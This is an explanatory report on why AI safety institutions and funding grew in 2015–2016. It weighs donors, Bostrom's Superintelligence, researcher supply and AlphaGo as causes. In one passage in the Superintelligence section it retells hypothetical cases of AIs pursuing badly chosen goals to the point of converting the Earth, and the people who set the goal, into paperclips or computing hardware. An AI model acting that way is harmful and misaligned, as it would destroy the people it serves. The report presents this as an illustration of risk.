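# Supply-side explanations for the growth of AI safety institutions in 2015–2016

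## What grew in 2015 and 2016, and what is a supply-side explanation?

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including systems more capable than people. In 2014, two small institutes did almost all of it. By the end of 2016, there were new university centres in England and California, safety researchers employed at DeepMind and OpenAI, and donors giving millions. Why the field grew then is open to dispute. Supply-side explanations attribute the growth to money, trained people and persuasive arguments that had accumulated for other reasons and were ready for use, rather than to the more obvious cause, alarm at striking AI results.

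### The field in 2014 and at the end of 2016

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford University. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history written when Oxford closed the institute, Sandberg (2024) recalls that FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. They studied human enhancement as well as AI and other threats to humanity's future. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Up to 2016, about 60 per cent of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, which funds interdisciplinary research at the university, and the rest came equally from the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors.

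The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It worked on mathematical problems about how a highly capable system would reason and how its goals could match human interests. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), it had one full-time technical researcher at the beginning of 2014 and four by March 2015. Donors gave it $1.24 million in 2014.

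A few smaller groups did related work. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States studied threats to human survival in general. AI Impacts, a website that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano launched in August 2014 with money channelled through MIRI, published research on when advanced AI might arrive. The Center for Applied Rationality ran workshops on reasoning skills, and some of the participants worked on AI.

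Two years later, more than fifty organisations had an explicit AI safety programme, though most were university teams with a single research grant. MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in January 2014, had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team, had perhaps one each. Together these four, the best-known technical groups, employed about a dozen people on safety. The growth was proportionally large but so small in absolute terms that a handful of gifts or hires could account for much of it.

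The main dates follow. Most come from *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March–May 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies |
| 1 July 2015 | FLI names the 37 teams that are to share about $7 million in research grants |
| December 2015 | The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge-led centre on the long-term effects of AI, launches; its work starts in 2016 |
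| 11 December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI, at that time a non-profit AI laboratory |
| 27 January 2016 | *Nature* publishes DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, a program that had beaten a professional player at the board game Go |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one |
| August 2016 | The computer scientist Stuart Russell opens the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley |
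| Late 2016 | Most of DeepMind's new safety researchers arrive |

As public news, AlphaGo came too late to have prompted anything above it in the table.

According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, FLI held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Musk then announced a gift of $10 million, and soon afterwards FLI called for proposals. Almost 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. It was a grant-making project started by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, built on his Facebook fortune. FLI's largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes this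 award as a joint grant to FHI and its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

### Counting the money

Seb Farquhar gave the most detailed estimates of spending in a post for the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. AI Impacts republished the post as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar estimates that spending nearly doubled from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015, then doubled to $6.56 million in 2016.

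Farquhar counted self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field pointed out to him. Where an organisation also did other work, he estimated the share that was AI safety. He left out research on verification, auditing or transparency that was done for other reasons. He had no budgets for the companies, so he used conversations to guess how much time individual researchers spent on safety and multiplied that by about $300,000 per person, which covers salary, overheads and computing. He assumed that winners of FLI grants spent none of the money in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later, because grants take months to pass through a university.

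MIRI's spending accounted for $0.70 million of the $1.53 million rise in 2015. The companies, which had spent nothing the year before, added another $0.70 million, and AI strategy (forecasting, policy and similar questions, chiefly at FHI) added $0.13 million. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) also reports growth that year, with its research team going from three to six and contributions rising 28 per cent to $1.58 million. On Farquhar's figures, MIRI's spending grew faster than its contributions, rising 74 per cent.

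In 2016 the rise was $3.28 million. Academic technical research went from zero to $1.22 million, which is 37 per cent of the increase. Company spending rose by $0.90 million, from $0.70 million to $1.60 million, which is another 27 per cent. Between them they make up $2.12 million, or about 65 per cent. AI strategy contributed $0.57 million, technical work at non-profits $0.19 million, ethics $0.19 million, outreach $0.17 million and rationality training $0.04 million. (Farquhar's text says that strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, while his own figures imply about 60. It is a reminder of how loose these numbers are.)

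The largest single piece of growth in 2016 was the academic $1.22 million, and all but about $50,000 of it was FLI grant money. It goes back to a gift that Musk announced in January 2015 and to awards that FLI made that July. It falls in 2016 only because of the spending schedule Farquhar assumed, under which the academic grants total roughly $3.2 million. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) expected most of the projects to start by September 2015. If the winners had spent even a tenth of the grant money that autumn, about $0.3 million would move from 2016 to 2015, and the 2016 rise would shrink from $3.28 million to about $2.6 million.

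The companies' $0.90 million covers three researchers for a year at $300,000 each, two at DeepMind and one at OpenAI. Even this is probably too high, since most of DeepMind's recruits arrived at the very end of the year and Farquhar seems to count them for the whole year. He also points out that several researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FHI and FLI. Each move raises total spending, because a researcher costs more at a company, but doesn't add anybody to the field.

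Counting by self-description has a drawback too, because some of the growth it records is an existing kind of research with a new label and a new funder. Alex Aiken of Stanford, for example, won an FLI grant to build AI software together with formal proofs that it does what its mathematics requires. Computer scientists had worked on software verification for decades, but the 2014 figure includes none of that work. Such work was counted only once FLI funded it under the heading of keeping AI beneficial. The figures don't show how much of the growth came from this kind of relabeling.

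Farquhar's figures have a more basic limit as evidence of why the field grew. He tried to date money by when people did the work, which is sensible for describing what the field was doing, but an explanation of growth has to account for decisions, which come earlier. His 2016 figure reflects many decisions made in 2015 and misses most of what donors decided in 2016. For example, Open Philanthropy awarded CHAI $5.6 million that August, but CHAI accounts for about $50,000 of his total for the year. His series is good evidence of the field's scale, but the dates of announcements and hires are better evidence of timing.

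### Supply, demand and triggers

A capability shock is an AI result or event that makes people who follow AI think powerful AI is nearer or more likely than they had believed. Headlines alone don't make a result a shock, and a private demonstration can be a shock to the few who see it.

In a demand-side explanation, institutions grew because a capability shock made safety work seem more necessary. In a supply-side explanation, they grew because money, trained people or persuasive arguments became available for reasons other than such a shock.

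"Supply" and "demand" are ambiguous when applied to donors. A foundation supplies money, but it also demands researchers, because it needs people who can use its funds. A company that advertises a safety job does both too. From here on, "supply" means the money, people and arguments that institutions are made of, and "demand" means only the felt need for safety work that a capability shock produces. The classification depends on why the money moved, not on who held it. The same Good Ventures grant would have a supply-side explanation if Good Ventures made it because it had a fortune to give away and a method for choosing causes, and a demand-side explanation if it did so because a new result frightened its staff.

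This report classifies arguments as supply-side because the dispute is about whether AI progress itself drove the growth, and a philosopher can make a good case about future machines in a year when no machine does anything remarkable. This differs from ordinary usage, in which a book that persuades people AI is dangerous creates demand for safety work. The classification would fail if the book was written or found its readers because of a capability shock. The book would then be a mediator, a cause that passes on the effect of an earlier one, and some of the credit would belong to the shock.

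Both supply-side and demand-side causes can be either triggers or enabling conditions. A trigger explains why something happened when it did, and an enabling condition is a standing circumstance without which the trigger would not have had that effect. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* presents an open letter of January 2015, signed by many leading AI researchers, as what moved Musk to fund the programme. If so, the letter was the trigger, and Musk's wealth and the nearly 300 teams able to write a proposal were enabling conditions. This trigger is on the supply side because the letter consisted of an argument and signatures. Long-standing worry about AI progress could be an enabling condition on the demand side.

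The distinction matters because the two kinds of explanation tend to fail in opposite ways. A fortune that was unspent in both 2010 and 2014 cannot by itself explain a change in 2015, so a supply-side explanation also has to show why the money was released or that the supply had grown. An explanation based only on a shock can account for alarm, but not for why the alarm led to research centres, which need money for salaries, rather than just newspaper articles.

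### A precedent in sociology

Sociologists had a version of this argument in the 1970s. The leading theories of social movements held that movements arise when people suffer some deprivation, come to share a belief about its cause, and organise. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted that grievances and movements were so closely linked. Several studies had found little relation between how deprived people were and whether they took part in protest. McCarthy and Zald proposed a weaker assumption, that grievances are one component of a movement and sometimes a secondary one. They were willing to suppose that any society always contains enough discontent to support a movement, provided that the movement is well organised and can draw on the resources of some established elite. If discontent is always plentiful, then differences in money, labour and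 organisation explain why movements grow. They described the approach as using "an explicit, if crude, supply and demand model".

One of their examples was the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. Old people had long needed money for medical care, but a lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the trade-union federation, organised them only after the bill was before Congress.

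Three of McCarthy and Zald's hypotheses carry over to AI safety. The first is that as people and institutions have more discretionary resources, meaning time and money they can easily reallocate, more becomes available to social movements in general. The second is that as more becomes available, new organisations are likelier to form to compete for it. The third is that organisations can grow on money from "conscience constituents", supporters who do not stand to benefit directly if the cause succeeds, even when the people who would benefit have little to give. McCarthy and Zald added that "issue entrepreneurs" can create grievances, which is close to the reason given above for counting arguments as part of supply.

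The fit is imperfect. Musk and Moskovitz are not conscience constituents in the full sense, because a donor who fears that advanced AI could kill everyone is also protecting himself. McCarthy and Zald acknowledged a more serious gap: their first two hypotheses concern the total size of the movement sector, not which cause will gain. Rising technology fortunes might explain why there was more philanthropy in 2015, but not why some of it went to AI safety rather than to malaria or climate change. Something else had to direct the money there, possibly a book, a movement, a donor's own convictions or a capability shock.

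The 1977 theory was not accepted in full. *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements* (Jenkins, 1983) proposed a model that added resources, organisation and political opportunity to discontent instead of replacing it. A university reading list, *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, describes some of the 1977 hypotheses as "clearly wrong" and others as "quite useful". This precedent shows that it is reasonable to propose a supply-side explanation of a movement, but whether one is true of AI safety depends on the evidence from 2015 and 2016.

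### The rival explanations

Several explanations are on offer, and more than one may be true. Each should leave its own traces in dates, budgets and staff histories.

- Capability shocks: AI results, AlphaGo being the best known, convinced researchers, donors and companies that powerful AI was coming sooner, and they set up institutions in response.
- *Superintelligence*: Bostrom's book of that name, which came out in 2014, gave scientists and donors an argument for taking the danger seriously that they had not met before in so complete a form.
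- Good Ventures' money: Open Philanthropy had a fortune to give away and a preference for neglected causes, those that receive little money and attention already, and AI safety was one of them.
- Technology founders: Musk, Tallinn (a founder of Skype) and the people behind OpenAI had private wealth and reasons of their own for spending it on AI.
- Effective altruism: a growing movement that uses evidence and argument to choose where money and careers do the most good directed both towards AI safety.
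- The researcher pipeline: MIRI and FHI had spent years running workshops, fellowships and jobs through which people learned to do this work, and the new institutions could hire them.
- A joint cause: money, people and arguments had all built up by 2015, none of them was enough alone, and some trigger, which may or may not have been a capability shock, brought them together.

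## How much of the growth could capability shocks have caused?

AlphaGo is the best-known candidate for a capability shock, but two others came earlier: a run of deep-learning results that began around 2012, and Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. They reached different people at different times, and if they led to new institutions, they did so in different ways.

### The deep-learning results

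Deep learning is a way of training neural networks, programs that adjust many internal numbers until they fit a set of examples. In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a network that recognised common objects, such as flowers, dogs and cars, with an accuracy that surprised other scientists. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives error rates for ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs label pictures and an answer counts as wrong if the right label is not among the program's five best guesses. The best team's error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010. The rate fell by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, compared with about 3 points in a normal year, and by 2015 it was 3.6 per cent, below the 5.1 per cent of a trained human. On a standard speech recognition test, the error rate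 fell from about 24 per cent to 16 per cent in 2011 and to 8 per cent by 2015.

Researchers could read about these results as they came out, but DeepMind's Atari player had a smaller audience at first. The program learned to play old video games such as Space Invaders, Pong and Breakout, and Larry Page, Google's chief executive, saw a demonstration before Google bought DeepMind. Karnofsky dates the program's human-like performance across many games, without tuning for each one, to 2015.

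For such a result to produce a safety institution, somebody has to see it and conclude that powerful AI is nearer than they thought. That person, or someone they talk to, must also believe that powerful AI would be dangerous and that research started now would help, and must have money or a job to offer. Only the first step is about capability, and people who took it, including some of the best-informed in the world, often responded by building more AI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the period, describes how companies competed for researchers after Hinton's paper. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered Hinton and his students $12 million to join it. Hinton held an auction instead, and Google won it at $44 million. By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind. The Atari demonstration made Page want to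 buy the company.

### Google's purchase of DeepMind

*Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported Google's purchase of DeepMind on 26 January 2014, and Google confirmed it the next day without naming a price. The news agency story *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of $400 million to $500 million, while Metz and colleagues give Google's offer as $650 million. DeepMind's website had a single page at the time, so outsiders had little to judge the company by except the price, which implied that Google expected a great deal from the technology. The founders, their investors and the rival bidders had known much more for a year or longer.

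The sale led directly to one new body, an oversight board. DeepMind's founders would sell only if Google kept their technology out of military use and let an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could do anything the brain can. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Metz and colleagues date the board's first meeting to 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. An article on the Oxford Martin School's website contrasts the board with those of other AI companies, which had a public presence. It is hard to find a capability shock in this sequence. The founders were already concerned about safety, and Google's money gave them the leverage to write that concern into a contract.

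Musk is the better case. He had invested in DeepMind and tried to talk Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, out of the sale. He told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," according to Fortune (2023), which draws on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. The purchase may have alarmed people about who would control AI without changing when they expected powerful AI to arrive, in which case it was not a capability shock.

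### AlphaGo and the calendar

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match in London. DeepMind kept the result quiet until the *Nature* paper came out the following January. According to Metz and colleagues, 200 million people watched the match against Lee Sedol in March, and most researchers had assumed such a win was another ten years away.

If AlphaGo set off the growth in institutions, the large commitments should have come after January 2016. Most of the dates and sums in the table come from *Timeline of AI safety*.

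| Date | Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Musk's gift for research grants through FLI | $10 million |
| March 2015 | Open Philanthropy names risks from AI a priority cause | none stated |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy adds to the FLI grants | $1.2 million |
| December 2015 | Launch of the Leverhulme Centre; announcement of OpenAI | $1 billion pledged to OpenAI |
| **27 January 2016** | ***Nature* publishes the AlphaGo paper** | |
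| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI a major priority for the year | none stated |
| June 2016 | Open Philanthropy grant for work by the economist Robin Hanson | $264,525 |
| August 2016 | Opening of CHAI, with an Open Philanthropy grant | $5.6 million over two years |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy grant to MIRI | $500,000 |
| November 2016 | Open Philanthropy grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group | $199,000 |
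| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy grant to AI Impacts | $32,000 |
| Late 2016 | Most of DeepMind's new safety researchers arrive | not public |

Before the paper, donors had committed $11.2 million to the FLI programme, and OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre already existed.

More than half of the growth in spending in 2016 was the delayed effect of decisions made in 2015, so AlphaGo could have caused less than half of it. In Farquhar's estimates, which AI Impacts republished, spending rose by $3.28 million in 2016, and about $1.17 million of that was academic work on the FLI grants of July 2015. Farquhar also assigns to 2016 about $0.56 million of Bostrom's FLI grant from the same round, which accounts for nearly all of the $0.57 million rise in AI strategy spending.

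That leaves about $1.55 million, of which the companies account for $0.90 million. If AlphaGo had caused all of this spending, it would explain roughly a third of the rise between 2014 and 2016. The real share must be smaller, because MIRI and OpenAI were already growing or hiring for their own reasons. But most of the money donors committed after the match wasn't spent until 2017 or later. Open Philanthropy's grants in the second half of the table total $6.6 million, about as much as the whole field spent in 2016, and the only other new money there is DeepMind's payroll. The case that AlphaGo caused the later growth therefore depends mostly on whether it influenced Open Philanthropy.

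### What insiders could have known

These are the dates when the news became public, and some of the key people could learn of the advances earlier. The field was small enough that a private shock to five or six donors and founders might have been enough to cause the growth.

Some of the progress on Go was published anyway. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described a twelve-layer network trained on records of human professional games. It predicted the expert's next move 55 per cent of the time, as well as a strong amateur could. Go programs of the day searched through possible continuations. This network did no searching, yet it beat one conventional program, GnuGo, in 97 per cent of games and was competitive with a leading program that simulated two million positions per move. Three of the four people who wrote the paper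 worked at DeepMind or Google Brain, and one of the Google researchers, Ilya Sutskever, left for OpenAI a year later. In the same month as that paper, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reported a similar network from the University of Edinburgh. It predicted moves less well, at 41 to 44 per cent depending on the dataset, but it also beat GnuGo consistently. Anybody who followed this work knew more than a year before the *Nature* paper that deep learning suited Go.

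So early news of Go could have reached OpenAI's founders, but it is doubtful that they learned anything important this way. Altman proposed an AI project to Musk on 25 May 2015, about five months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. His stated reason, in a message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, was that someone other than Google should develop AI first.

DeepMind's investors were best placed to see its progress, but their donations fit the insider theory badly. Tallinn and Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who was DeepMind's first major backer, had both been funding AI safety work before 2012, so they did not need DeepMind's results to persuade them. Thiel's last donation in the area appears to date from 2015, the year in which others began to give heavily. If private knowledge of DeepMind's progress had been driving donors, he should have been among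 those most affected.

Musk fits the capability-shock explanation better. He put money into DeepMind around 2012, partly to stay close to the technology, and lost his stake when Google bought the company. As an investor, he was well placed to follow work like the Atari player. But according to Metz and colleagues, the conversation that first worried him took place before he invested, over lunch in the SpaceX cafeteria. Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there, which Musk had not considered. Hassabis's argument did not depend on anything a program had done. What Musk learned as an investor may have deepened the worry, though a year passed between the sale and his gift to FLI.

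### Open Philanthropy's reasons in May 2016

On 6 May 2016, less than eight weeks after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, Open Philanthropy announced that AI would be a major priority. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, published a post on AI timelines the same day. The post is the best available test of whether the match mattered, because Karnofsky explained in it what evidence he relied on and how heavily.

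He defined "transformative AI" roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was moderately confident that the chance of it arriving within twenty years was at least 10 per cent, and highly confident that a thorough investigation would find a chance of at least 1 per cent.

Karnofsky began with surveys of experts and with trends in computing power, and gave neither much weight. In the survey he thought most useful, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked researchers when there would be a 10 per cent chance that machines could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. He suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought.

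Daniel Dewey, who had moved from academic work on AI safety to Open Philanthropy in 2015, compiled the list of recent results, choosing ones that had impressed or surprised academic AI researchers. The list has four entries: computer vision, speech recognition, Go, and the spread of deep learning to new tasks such as Atari games, translation and describing pictures in sentences. Karnofsky called it "debatable" whether AlphaGo's performance should count as surprising, or as a major leap, given how much money and hardware had gone into it. He counted it as another case in which deep learning had helped a machine surpass the best humans.

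The list as a whole interested him because it bore on how AI advances. Powerful AI is probably far away if every intellectual skill needs its own specialised method, but it could come fast if a few general methods cover many skills. Most past progress seemed to him to have come from specialised methods, though the success of one technique in vision, speech, games and translation was some evidence for general ones. This reasoning would hardly change if AlphaGo were removed from the list.

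Karnofsky gave the most weight to long discussions with three early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They had spent several months working with three other researchers on a list of "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. It was not clear that the list was very long or that any of the problems would take decades of trial and error to solve. Together, the group's estimates implied a chance of 10 per cent or more. Karnofsky said his own figure would have been lower if the list had been longer or more varied, if the advisers had given lower estimates, or if surveys or computing trends had pointed to a later date, but he did not mention a different result in Seoul.

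Karnofsky wrote in the post that without the 10 per cent view, AI "would probably still be a focus area", but a lower priority. If he was right, progress in deep learning helps explain the amount Open Philanthropy gave much more than its decision to give at all. The earlier dates are consistent with this. GiveWell's page on the FLI grant dates the choice of AI risk as a priority cause to March 2015, before AlphaGo had played Fan Hui. Staff had by then been discussing the subject informally for several years, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky also described changing his mind over several years.

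However, the post is a public justification, and the conversations behind it were mostly undocumented. The advisers were working on their list in the months when AlphaGo was in the news. They may have raised their estimates because of it, and Karnofsky could have been influenced by the change without citing the match. AlphaGo did not start the 2016 commitment, but it may well have made it larger.

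CHAI's opening that August has a similar history. Its founder, Stuart Russell, co-wrote the standard AI textbook, whose December 2009 edition already discussed "Friendly AI", the Singularity Institute's name for AI with safe goals. He signed the open letter of January 2015 and spoke on a panel about AI risk with Musk and Bostrom in August 2015. Russell and the main funder were both committed before January 2016, so the match could have hastened the centre's opening but is unlikely to have inspired it.

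Of the commitments made in this period, DeepMind's safety hires at the end of 2016 best fit the timing of AlphaGo. But concern about safety at DeepMind was older than AlphaGo. Shane Legg, one of the founders, had once received a prize from the Singularity Institute. Success at Go might have persuaded the company that the problem was now urgent, or the company might simply have found suitable people that year, and the dates fit both explanations.

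### Two quiet years after 2012

AlphaGo can explain only a modest part of the growth, so the deep-learning results are the strongest candidate left, since they came early enough to affect everything in the table. But *Timeline of AI safety* lists only two new organisations concerned with AI risk in 2012 and 2013, the Cambridge centre on existential risk and the Foundational Research Institute. Both date from July 2013, and AI was only part of what either studied. Companies had reacted to the same results within months, with auctions, takeover bids and new laboratories. If the results were alarming, it is odd that people worried about AI risk took two years longer to act than companies seeking profit.

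A defender of the demand-side explanation can reply that alarm spreads slowly. A company can profit from a better image classifier at once, but the classifier gives nobody an obvious reason for fear. It took several advances to suggest that a single method was behind the gains in vision, speech and games. Karnofsky, who had expert friends and a staff, still needed about a year of investigation to settle on his 10 per cent. Not everyone in the field thinks that a single event can raise the alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2017, nineteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

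This reply is reasonable, and probably true of some people, but it makes it hard to credit both the 2012 results and the March 2016 match. If alarm takes two or three years to turn into institutions, the 2012 results can explain growth in 2015, but the match should have had its main effect in 2018 or 2019 and can't explain a centre that opened five months after it. Crediting both requires the earlier results to have prepared people to react quickly to the later one. That is possible, but the main people who acted in 2016 had already committed themselves in 2015. A delay of unstated length is also too easy to fit to the dates, since almost any growth after 2012 would count as a response to the 2012 results.

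Progress in deep learning could also have helped by enlarging the supply of researchers, even if none of them were alarmed by it. Karnofsky noted that excitement over the results was quickly drawing researchers into machine learning, and that attendance at the field's main conference had been climbing for years. When FLI called for proposals in 2015, more people were able to answer than would have been in 2010.

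Something else that happened during the delay could also have contributed to the growth. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, after the first deep-learning results and before Musk's gift. Anyone who became worried about AI that winter could have been responding to the results, to the book, or to both, if the results led them to take the book seriously.

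## Did Superintelligence and its reception change the minds that mattered?

Little of the argument in *Superintelligence* was new. Bostrom argues that once a machine can do most human work as well as a person can, one far more capable than any human could follow very quickly, and that the result might be an extremely powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests. GiveWell retold two of his illustrations in its 2015 report on the subject. In one, an AI that runs a factory aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. In the other, an AI has to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and turns the Solar System into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. Both machines correctly understand and pursue the goals they were given, but their makers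 chose those goals badly. Researchers use the term "value alignment problem" for the task of giving a machine goals that match human values.

### A wider audience and its critics

For years, MIRI's staff had made much the same case as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but to a small audience. The book became a New York Times bestseller. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, and Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he shared Musk's concern.

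The book does not explain all of this attention, because some of the much-repeated comments by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking came before it went on sale in July. Those comments prompted the computer scientist Lanier (2014) to respond in *The Myth Of AI* on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate. Edge's editor traced his own interest to a CNBC report on the two men dated 21 June. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) nonetheless describes their comments as apparently "heavily informed" by Bostrom.

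Lanier thought that talk of AI taking over added a layer of religion to a technical field. He worried that it led researchers to promise too much, disappoint their funders and lose their grants, and that it let companies present translation software as an independent mind and so avoid paying the human translators whose work it depends on. He may well have been right, but none of this shows that a powerful machine with a badly chosen goal would be harmless. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014), a blog survey of that autumn's sceptics, also discusses the philosopher John Searle, who had written on the subject in *The New York Review of Books* in October. Searle's best-known thought experiment, the Chinese Room, is meant to show that a computer can be very clever without knowing anything, but such a computer could still turn the Earth into paperclips.

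MIRI replied that some of the Edge contributors probably hadn't had time to read the book. Stuart Russell (2014) also answered them in *Of myths and moonshine*. In the passage GiveWell quotes, he wrote that nobody needs to prove AI will end the world, because a convincing argument that the chance is more than infinitesimal is enough. GiveWell agreed with him that many critics had attacked the wrong targets, such as conscious machines full of negative emotions.

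The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) later made a better objection, that Bostrom declares AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods, goals and successes. Joseph Weizenbaum, by contrast, had built the conversation program ELIZA before he warned the public about it. But the book could influence people who never weighed its arguments. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), which is about a later book by Russell, treats *Superintelligence* as something people could point to as proof that serious thinkers took AI safety seriously. The book influenced Karnofsky largely in this way.

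### Karnofsky and the missing experts

Open Philanthropy deliberately gave its leaders' personal judgement a lot of weight when choosing causes. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his shift from sceptic to advocate a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk. The post, published on 6 September 2016, links to a much longer personal document that Open Philanthropy described as a fuller account of how his thinking had changed.

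Holden Karnofsky first heard of AI risk in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. He found the topic fascinating, and he accepted that very powerful AI seemed possible and would have no particular reason to share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he looked for endorsements from people with relevant expertise and found almost none. He took this as the most important fact about MIRI. He reasoned that an important subject usually has experts, and that the experts on this one probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

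MIRI had not helped its own case, because its staff seemed to think they might build artificial general intelligence themselves, well before anyone else. Many supporters told him that MIRI's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity, although MIRI consistently rejected such arguments.

By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had guessed the experts' counterargument. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. He thought it might be a tool, which works out an answer and leaves people to act on it. Friends in technical fields found this intuitive, and none of the MIRI supporters he asked could explain well why agents were likely. He published the objection that year with his other criticisms of MIRI.

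Karnofsky began to have doubts in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in MIRI's topics, or were afraid of looking unserious, but didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. GiveWell started a short investigation in January 2014. In June, Karnofsky wrote that he was trying to work out whether the experts were inactive because they were justifiably confident or because they had neglected something worth doing. He guessed that they had neglected it.

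Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw, some from AI researchers, did not convince him, and none of the researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. His friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He called all this his "most dramatic update" on whether the experts had good reasons for their silence.

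*Superintelligence* influenced Karnofsky mostly by helping him work out why experts had been silent about MIRI's arguments. He thought they either knew of a refutation or had never given the matter much thought. More years of silence could not have shown which was true, because both explanations predicted it. A widely read book by an Oxford professor gave the experts a reason to speak. When they raised weak objections, or seemed to be meeting the ideas for the first time, a hidden refutation became much less likely. MIRI's arguments were no better than before, but Karnofsky had learned that expert opinion was weaker evidence against them than he had thought. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

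This inference is only as good as the sample of experts. GiveWell treated the Edge discussion as broadly representative of the case against worrying about AI. Edge's list of respondents includes Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but also the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Lawrence Krauss and Michael Shermer, a writer on pseudoscience. Weak objections from such a mixed group would be poor evidence of what a machine-learning researcher would have said. GiveWell also approached senior computer scientists directly, and when its staff heard that FLI was planning a conference on the subject, they paused their investigation to wait for it.

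### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), funding and organisational support came from Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The organising committee included Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. They admitted no journalists, and nobody could share a talk without the speaker's permission. Separate sessions covered economics, law, and how and when people might create human-level AI. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy.

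In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that about 80 people attended the conference. She said that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and that by the end essentially everyone had signed the open letter. MIRI's representative had a similar impression, recalling in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that he arrived ready to answer people who doubted the danger and found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that serious challenges lay ahead. But the organisers had chosen the guests, and a researcher who thought the subject silly had little reason to give up a long weekend for it.

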